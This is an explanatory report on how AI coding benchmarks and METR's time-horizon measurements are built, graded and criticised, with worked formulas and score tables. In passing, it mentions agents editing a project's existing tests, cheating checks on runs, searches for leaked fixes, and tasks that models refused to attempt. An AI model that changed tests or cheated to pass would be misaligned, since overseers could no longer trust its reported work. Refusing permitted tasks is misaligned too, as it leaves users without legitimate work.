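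Building tasks with experts also takes a lot of labor. Thirty-nine engineers contributed to ExpertCrowd-SWE, but the final 100 tasks come from just 17 of them. For the first version of FrontierCode, open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, or at least 6,000 hours in all.

FrontierCode combines several of these methods. Maintainers start from real changes and requests in their own projects and rework them. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Cognition, which owns the benchmark, keeps the tasks private. Related fixes may still be public, and an agent could search for them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that runs flagged for unfair internet use score zero.

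### Longer tasks graded by tests

The detailed requirements in SWE-bench Pro give the agent some of what an engineer would normally have to work out. The instructions also said that agents didn't need to write tests, and Shi says this discouraged even strong models from checking their own work. Since the repair, the best model has solved nearly all the tasks, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

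DeepSWE's 113 tasks come from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, each model attempts the full set four times in the mini-SWE-agent harness, without internet access, and its score is the share of runs that pass. A run that times out counts as a failure, but one that stops because of a technical fault on the provider's side doesn't count.

DeepSWE's graders are meant to check what the code does, not how the agent wrote it. Shi's example is a function that runs a piece of the user's code. The tests give it one piece that finishes at once and one that takes a while, and check that it waits for the slow one. They don't depend on what the agent named its helper functions, which avoids the problem with `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. In mid-2026, Anthropic's models were weak at requests with several parts, like this one. In the runs Datacurve examined,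 they left out part of the request roughly two times in three.

Shi acknowledges that the benchmark contains relatively little bug-hunting or *refactoring* (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). The top scores have also become too close to rank. On 4 October 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all scored between 71.4% and 72.3%.

Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of work that an agent can do by typing commands, including software engineering. In one task, which Cognition quotes, the agent has to replace part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with a version that gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. The instructions state exactly what the grader will check, so the agent doesn't have to guess what the user wants, and the difficulty is in the programming.

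The Terminal-Bench team maintains the benchmark like software. Version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks. The team removed eight tasks from the previous version: two that had become too easy, two with public solutions, two that models refused to attempt, and two with unresolved technical or quality problems. It revised about 20 others and raised the time limit to eight hours for every task. When the first digit of the version number changes, users must run the agents again. When the second changes, they need only regrade the old runs, and when the third changes, the old results remain valid.

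Terminal-Bench scores depend heavily on the version. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 87.6% in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) and 64.8% in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. The harnesses differ, and the newer version also has different, harder tasks.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared human code review with automatic tests.

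METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a study of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do the main job correctly. METR estimated that a human would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each patch, while the original programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per task. So the patches were probably useful drafts, though METR calls these time estimates very rough. Both projects also have stricter standards than most.

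In a later, larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR had four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by five models. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from humans.

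The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had been accepted before, so review is evidently a noisy measure. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR would report 34/68, or 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the bug or broke existing code, which makes them false positives as defined in the previous section.

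These results don't establish a fixed limit on what models can do. Each agent got one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, and most of its improvement over Claude 4 Opus was in code quality. Newer models may do better, but newer benchmarks that grade quality also show a gap.

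### Grading quality as well as behaviour

Benchmark designers often grade what tests can't measure with a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria. A language model usually judges whether the agent's work meets each one. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* (May 2026) combines rubrics with tests to grade three kinds of work that bug-fixing benchmarks mostly leave out.

In 124 of its 284 tasks, the agent answers a question about a codebase. In one, it must explain why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 ran the software, created two contacts with the same reply address and reproduced the fault. But it failed the task because it never tested what happens when no contact matches, which the rubric also required.

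In another 90 tasks, the agent must write tests. The grader runs the tests twice, once on the working code and once after replacing the relevant code with a version that does nothing. Useful tests pass the first time and fail the second. The rubric then checks whether the tests cover the important cases.

The last 70 tasks are refactoring, where the gap between passing the tests and writing good code is widest. Judged by tests alone, every model would pass 60% to 80% of these tasks. With the rubric included, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 48.6%. For example, agents often moved code to a better place but left the old copies behind. These results support METR's finding, using newer models and a different method, though how strict to make the rubric was a matter of judgment.

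FrontierCode tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's patch. Some of its criteria are *blockers*, meaning that the project's maintainer would refuse a patch that failed any of them. A run that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a C++ project in which the agent has to send all warnings through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. Users would see the same text, but if a programmer later changed where the new function sends warnings, only the first line of each warning would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

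That is a real flaw, but it may not deserve a zero, since another maintainer might have merged the patch and tidied it up later. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of human patches that earlier reviewers had accepted, so "mergeable" depends partly on who is judging. FrontierCode deals with this by letting each project's own maintainers set the criteria. This makes the grading consistent, though it still reflects those maintainers' preferences.

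Several of FrontierCode's other checks address faults described earlier. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. Limits on the number of files and lines changed catch unnecessary edits. For some tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so a correct solution with a differently named function can pass. The authors also try to trick their graders with deliberately bad solutions and check whether unusual but correct ones pass.

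Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also separates models better. The scores of the eight models Cognition compares are within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but span 28 points on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 drops from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%.

### Partial credit

On a long task, an agent may complete most of the work and still fail one test. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives credit for the parts that work. Each task has a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. If cᵢ is the run's result on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight, then the basic score is

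w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Two rules can lower it:

- If the run fails a blocker, its score can't exceed a cap that the task's author has set, such as 0.60.
- If the run fails a *gate*, its score is 0. A typical gate is that the agent must not have altered the project's existing tests.

Take an invented task in which the agent adds a feature for users to download their personal data.

| Criterion | Weight | Result |
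|---|---|---|
| The download contains the user's profile and posts | 0.40 | 1 |
| It works for very large accounts | 0.30 | 1 |
| It leaves out the stored password (blocker, cap 0.60) | 0.20 | 0 |
| The user can choose the file format | 0.10 | 1 |

The basic score is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.80. Since the run failed a blocker, the cap reduces this to 0.60. If the agent had also edited the project's existing tests and the task had a gate against that, the run would score 0. FrontierCode's rule would give this run 0 even without the gate, because it failed a blocker, and so would ordinary pass/fail grading.

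Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task in October 2026. The table compares their average scores with the share of runs that earned full credit:

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
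| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

Partial credit gives more information than pass/fail grading about models that rarely finish a task. Under pass/fail grading, the bottom four models would all score between 1% and 4% and be hard to tell apart. With partial credit, they score between 32% and 40%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% but fully completed the work in about a quarter of its runs. A user who needs a finished feature would care more about the completion rate, while one who plans to finish the work by hand might prefer the average. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and a change worth 0.60 doesn't necessarily save 60% of the labour.

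Partial credit can also hide serious damage. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 long tasks and separately scored how much existing behaviour they preserved. The agents preserved more than 98% on average, but in roughly 12% to 30% of cases they broke something, which could be enough to stop the release of a real product. Blockers and gates are meant to prevent high scores in such cases. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, they lowered the scores of about one run in ten, and without them Claude Opus 5.5's average would have been 3.7 points higher.

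Scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE are low partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final tasks to be hard for current models. This leaves room to measure progress, but it means the scores don't measure how often an agent would fail at an engineer's ordinary work.

The first version of FrontierCode shows how strong this effect can be. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. From the first two figures one can work out its score on the easiest 50:

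(150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) / 50 = 86.8

The same model, under the same kind of grading, scores about 87% or 13% depending on which third of the tasks is counted. The 87% is approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning effort, which may differ between the sets.

### Leading scores in late 2026

These are the leading results on each benchmark, with the date of the results or of their publication:

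| Benchmark | Date | Leading score | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, repaired version | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 99.4% | Tasks that pass tests | Dan and colleagues |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 4 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and three others, 71.4–72.3% | Runs that pass tests | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 1–10 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 67.3% | Average partial credit | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
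| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 64.8% | Runs that pass tests | Snorkel AI |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 27 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% | Rubric score, zero if a blocker fails | Cognition |
| SWE Atlas | May 2026 | GPT-5.4, 43.5% | Runs that pass tests and required rubric items | *SWE Atlas* |
| Real-SWE | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 38.8% | Runs that solve the task | Specific Labs |

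The SWE Atlas result is much older than the others, and current models would probably score higher.

Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 72% on DeepSWE and 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0. The grading rules alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 72% of a model's runs behave correctly, that 70% of those also pass the blockers for quality and scope, and that the runs that pass earn 90% of the available points on average. The DeepSWE-style score would be 72%, and the FrontierCode-style score would be 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 45%. The 70% and 90% are invented, and the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, instructions and harnesses. The DeepSWE score estimates how often the model's code works on that benchmark's tasks, while the FrontierCode score estimates how well its code meets maintainers' standards on Cognition's tasks, so neither is the model's "true" coding ability.

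It is harder to explain why some models' scores fall so much further than others'. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is level with Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but gets less than half its score on both ExpertCrowd-SWE (32.5% against 67.3%) and FrontierCode 2.0 (19.3% against 45.5%). DeepSeek's model may write code that works but is incomplete or hard to maintain. Contamination may also explain the gap, since DeepSWE's tasks and reference solutions have been public for months and newer models could have trained on them. There is no direct evidence of this, but the possibility is a reason to give more weight to benchmarks that keep some tasks private.

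### The companies behind the benchmarks

Most of these benchmarks come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Datacurve makes training data for coding models. Scale AI sells data and evaluation services to the companies whose models it tests. Toptal supplies experts, and ExpertCrowd-SWE serves as advertising for what they can produce. All three companies benefit if AI developers believe that existing benchmarks are poor and that models still need difficult, expert-made tasks.

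Cognition has a more direct interest, because it sells a coding agent called Devin and includes its own model, SWE-2, in FrontierCode's rankings. There is no obvious sign that it designed the new version to favour its own model, since SWE-2 fell from third of eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. Terminal-Bench has a different tie to the industry, in that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers help pay for its leaderboard runs.

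These interests make it important that outsiders can check the results, though they don't make the results wrong. Anyone can run the public tasks of DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and Toptal has released about a quarter of its tasks, along with their graders. Cognition says that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Because the tasks are private, that figure rests on Cognition's own analysis.

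## Task difficulty measured in human working time

The same model can score 72% on one coding benchmark and 45% on another, and neither score measures how large a task the model can handle. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then uses these ratings to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed with a stated probability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

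### From stopwatch to horizon

METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that it updates with new measurements. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can grade. They range from looking up a fact to jobs that take a person more than a day. The measurement has four steps:

1. **Time people on each task.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
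2. **Run the model.** The agent makes six runs at each task. METR then checks the runs for cheating and rescores some by hand, which can matter a lot, as with its disputed estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. **Fit a curve.** The curve predicts the chance of success from the task's length.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

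The human timings are incomplete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four human attempts on a typical task. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in its early-2026 set, so it used an expert's estimate for each of those.

The curve in the third step is a logistic curve. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

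log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, whose logarithm is zero. METR estimates α and β separately for each model. A larger α means a more capable model, and a larger β means that its success rate drops faster as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty. Setting the left side to zero gives the 50% horizon:

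50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the fit.

### What a two-hour horizon does and doesn't mean

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

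The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs AI could do. METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon couldn't take over every job with an eight-hour day. First, the people METR times are new to the project, like a freelancer or a new hire, and an employee who knows the code would do much more in the same time. Second, the tasks come from a few technical fields. Third, most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

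Even within those fields, a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average over tasks the model nearly always solves, tasks it never solves and some in between.

### A worked example from 2025

METR's August 2025 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 are far out of date as a guide to what models can do, but they illustrate how the curve works. METR's report, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for an 80% success rate.

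Two points are enough to fix the curve. From 25 minutes to 137 minutes is log₂(137/25) ≈ 2.45 doublings. Over that distance the logarithm of the odds falls from log 4 ≈ 1.39 to 0, so

β ≈ 1.39 / 2.45 ≈ 0.565

Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. The same curve gives a length for any other success rate:

| Predicted success | Length of task |
|---|---|
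| 99% | about 29 seconds |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | about 12½ hours |

For the first row, a 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, and log 99 ≈ 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by 0.565 gives about 8.1 doublings, and halving 137 minutes that many times leaves about half a minute.

The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, which implies a 99% horizon of half a minute. This estimate isn't worth much, because an error of five minutes in the 80% horizon changes it by a factor of two. The 99% horizon would be 14 seconds if the 80% horizon were 20 minutes, and 54 seconds if it were 30 minutes.

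METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. For example, if faulty tests rejected correct solutions on 2% of runs at every task length, even a perfect model would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

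The 80% figure has a milder version of the same problem. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains that a curve with only two parameters can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. Suppose a new model solves more of the 12-hour tasks than its predecessor and does equally well on the short ones. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter and may cross 80% at a shorter length, which would lower the model's 80% horizon even though the model has improved. METR says a more flexible curve would be better, and that it had kept the simple one partly so that people could understand the method and partly because the 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought.

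### Running out of hard tasks

A logistic curve is easiest to fit when the model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others of about the same length. Once a model solves nearly every task, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's original set would take a person eight hours or more.

In January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and the number of long ones to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. It also moved to new software for running the agents, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the results, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals for the new estimates:

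| Model | Original set | Expanded set | Interval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon rose by more than an hour although the model had not changed. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance. The new software had a smaller effect, though two of the five models METR compared on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

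The revision also changed the estimated rate of progress, because it lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. When METR combined the new estimates with the old ones for the earliest models, the longest horizon still doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the expanded set measures something slightly different.

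The larger set soon became too easy as well, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that month. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there were few very long tasks and that many of their human times were guesses. She put more weight on a simpler count of the tasks the model solved. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated at over eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

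The 12-hour figure already includes a correction that METR made on 3 March to its *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Such a penalty tends to flatten the curve. If a model passes nearly all the short tasks and there are few long tasks to constrain the fit, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which would explain why the mistake raised the newest models' horizons most.

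By May the task set could no longer reliably measure the best models, because only a handful of its tasks were longer than 16 hours. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR staff have replied that money isn't the only obstacle to adding more long tasks. Timing people on the existing tasks had already taken several researcher-years, and when METR and Epoch AI built a set of longer tasks together, models could solve part of it before it was finished. A deeper problem, according to Cotra, is that a team can split a month-long project into parts, while one person has to debug a failing test alone because each step depends on the last. If most very long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle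 projects of almost any size, and a single number of hours would stop being informative. She doubts that splitting projects up would fully work, since dividing a six-month project well could itself take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring how long a whole team would need instead.

### The November 2026 update

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) estimates that horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

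The 27 hours are about three and a half eight-hour days, though some press reports called them "a work week". The model is expected to fail half of the tasks that take people that long.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means that horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace of seven months. This doubling time is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days that METR reported in January for different starting years, so it isn't evidence of a recent acceleration. The two end points give a slightly slower rate, since growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two calculations needn't agree exactly, because the tasks have changed and METR fits a trend to a series of models.

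In January Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, she decided this was much too low and predicted over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. In the update, METR measured 27 hours, which is close to her first guess, though the comparison is loose because the new tasks differ from the ones she had in mind.

METR also added tasks on which success is harder to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

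A likely reason is how developers train the models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many solutions and the training rewards the ones that work. This is easy when a program can run the code or check the sum, but much harder when nobody can define success exactly or when it takes months to find out, as with choosing a research direction.

Models are improving on these tasks too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a year after rating every model "clearly below the bar". No design was good enough for METR to use in its own work, so the bar must be lower than that standard.

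On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested. Together, the results support fast improvement on checkable work and real but poorly measured improvement elsewhere. There are still too few judgement tasks to estimate a growth rate for them. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the 27-hour figure is less reliable than one based on timing people.

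### Does twice the time mean twice the difficulty?

METR assumes in its curve that every doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula, −β log₂(t), with a flexible curve shared by all the models, to estimate from the data how difficulty rises with time.

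The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly any harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

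To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian trained their statistical models on some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their two versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. The improvement came mostly from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

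The criticism therefore affects the early part of the chart more than the recent part, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The criticism is also another reason to distrust the half-minute figure for GPT-5, since the extrapolation from 25 minutes down to 29 seconds crosses the flat band.

They also estimated a general ability score for each model, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the improved horizons they had estimated did. So METR's numbers may be a very good measure of how models compare on these tasks, even where the values in minutes are inaccurate.

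Their warning about longer tasks matters more for 2026. The relationship between task length and difficulty may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, the top of the old range. If difficulty flattens out again there, a modest improvement in models could raise horizons sharply, but if it gets steeper, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

METR had said in January that a more flexible curve would be preferable. It tried one in March, fitting a separate curve to each model, but this predicted no better than the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think their curve predicted better because it was shared across all the models.

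### How wrong could the human times be?

METR treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, asked what happens if it isn't, since many tasks have only a few timings and others have none. The reanalysis gave these results:

- Allowing for the uncertainty in human times makes the confidence intervals 14% wider.
- Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.
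- If the human times are all off in the same direction, by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down.
- The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version.

An error of 2.3 times would be large. It would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time survives because the same error applies to every model. If all the human times are too short by a factor k, every horizon is too short by the same factor, and

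log₂(k × horizon) = log₂(k) + log₂(horizon)

The trend line moves up by log₂(k), but its slope stays the same. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

The direction of the error is less clear. Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look quicker than they are, so the horizons are too short. But METR believes its times are generally too long compared with those of professionals who already know the project, which would make the horizons too long.

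One kind of error could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. Newer models' horizons depend most on the hardest tasks, so METR would be underestimating recent progress.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four growth curves that describe the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR says that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date), and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. This reasonably defends the exponential as a description of the past, but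 it doesn't answer Moss's point about the future.

The wide intervals have also drawn criticism. In the discussion of shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025), one reader noted that Claude Opus 4.5's first estimate, 4 hours 49 minutes, had an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and concluded that there wasn't enough data. METR staff agree that the intervals are wide but say that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for all the models. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy, every model's horizon is too long, but their order may still be right.

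### The gap between test tasks and real work

The largest discrepancy is between horizons on test tasks and horizons on work inside AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original task set. Naam (2026) quantified the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data that OpenAI and Google had published. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Google's internal horizon was about nine minutes, which implies an extrapolated horizon of around six hours.

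The "33 times" and "41 times" describe errors in estimates, not in METR's own measurements. The estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, to guess what horizon METR would have found for each model. Using the 80% success horizon adds to the uncertainty because it is the less reliable of METR's two figures. Employees' requests may also assume background knowledge that the model lacks, or may be impossible to carry out.

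Still, the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap also fits METR's findings that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and a factor of 33 or 41 is well within that range. Naam's numbers are a strong objection to reading a 27-hour horizon as a forecast for everyday work, which METR also warns against.

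Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company. If the pattern continues, the doubling time, which has held up best under reanalysis, would describe progress on checkable tasks but not on the work that companies give their models.

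## Reliability across repeated attempts

GPT-5's time horizon of about two hours is an average over tasks on which its reliability varied widely. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, METR's usual six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks (2 × ½⁶).

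To capture such differences, evaluators also report how often an agent succeeds at least once in several runs and how often it succeeds every time.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs solves a task, and *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs solve it. Both are averaged over all tasks, and with a single run both equal pass@1. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall, so neither figure is very informative unless the publisher also gives k.

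Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval, took pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and gave it the estimator that researchers now use. They wanted to know whether a model could find a correct program in at least one of many tries. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for customer service. An agent handles requests, such as returning a water bottle, from a customer played by a language model, and the grader checks that the shop's database ends up in the one correct state. The customer's wording changes from run to run but the request stays the same, and a shop needs its agent to get that request right for every customer.

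To estimate either measure, evaluators run the agent m times on a task and count the successes, c. For that task,

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task in three of five runs, and k is 2. There are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to pick two runs. One pair has two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs have two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3.

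A simpler method uses the observed success rate of 3/5 directly, giving 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2. Chen and colleagues warn against this for pass@k because it is biased, and it is also biased for pass^k. It in effect allows the same run to be drawn twice. If the agent's true chance of success is 0.6, the true pass^2 is 0.36. Over many batches of five runs, counting pairs gives 0.36 on average, while squaring the success rate gives 0.408. For pass@2, the true value is 0.84 and the simpler method gives 0.792 on average.

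The number of runs per task must be at least k, and extra runs make the estimate steadier. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Agents cost far more to run, so three runs per task is common, and the five used in ExpertCrowd-SWE is relatively high. With three runs and k = 3, each task's score can only be 0 or 1.

### Equal averages, opposite behaviour

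A hypothetical model A always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others, while a hypothetical model B solves each task on 60% of its attempts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@3 | 60% | 93.6% |
| pass^3 | 60% | 21.6% |

Model B's figures are 1 − 0.4³ and 0.6³. Both models would score about 60% on a single run of the benchmark, but a user of Model A can learn which tasks to give it. Model B has no such pattern to learn, though running it again usually helps if the user can recognise a correct result.

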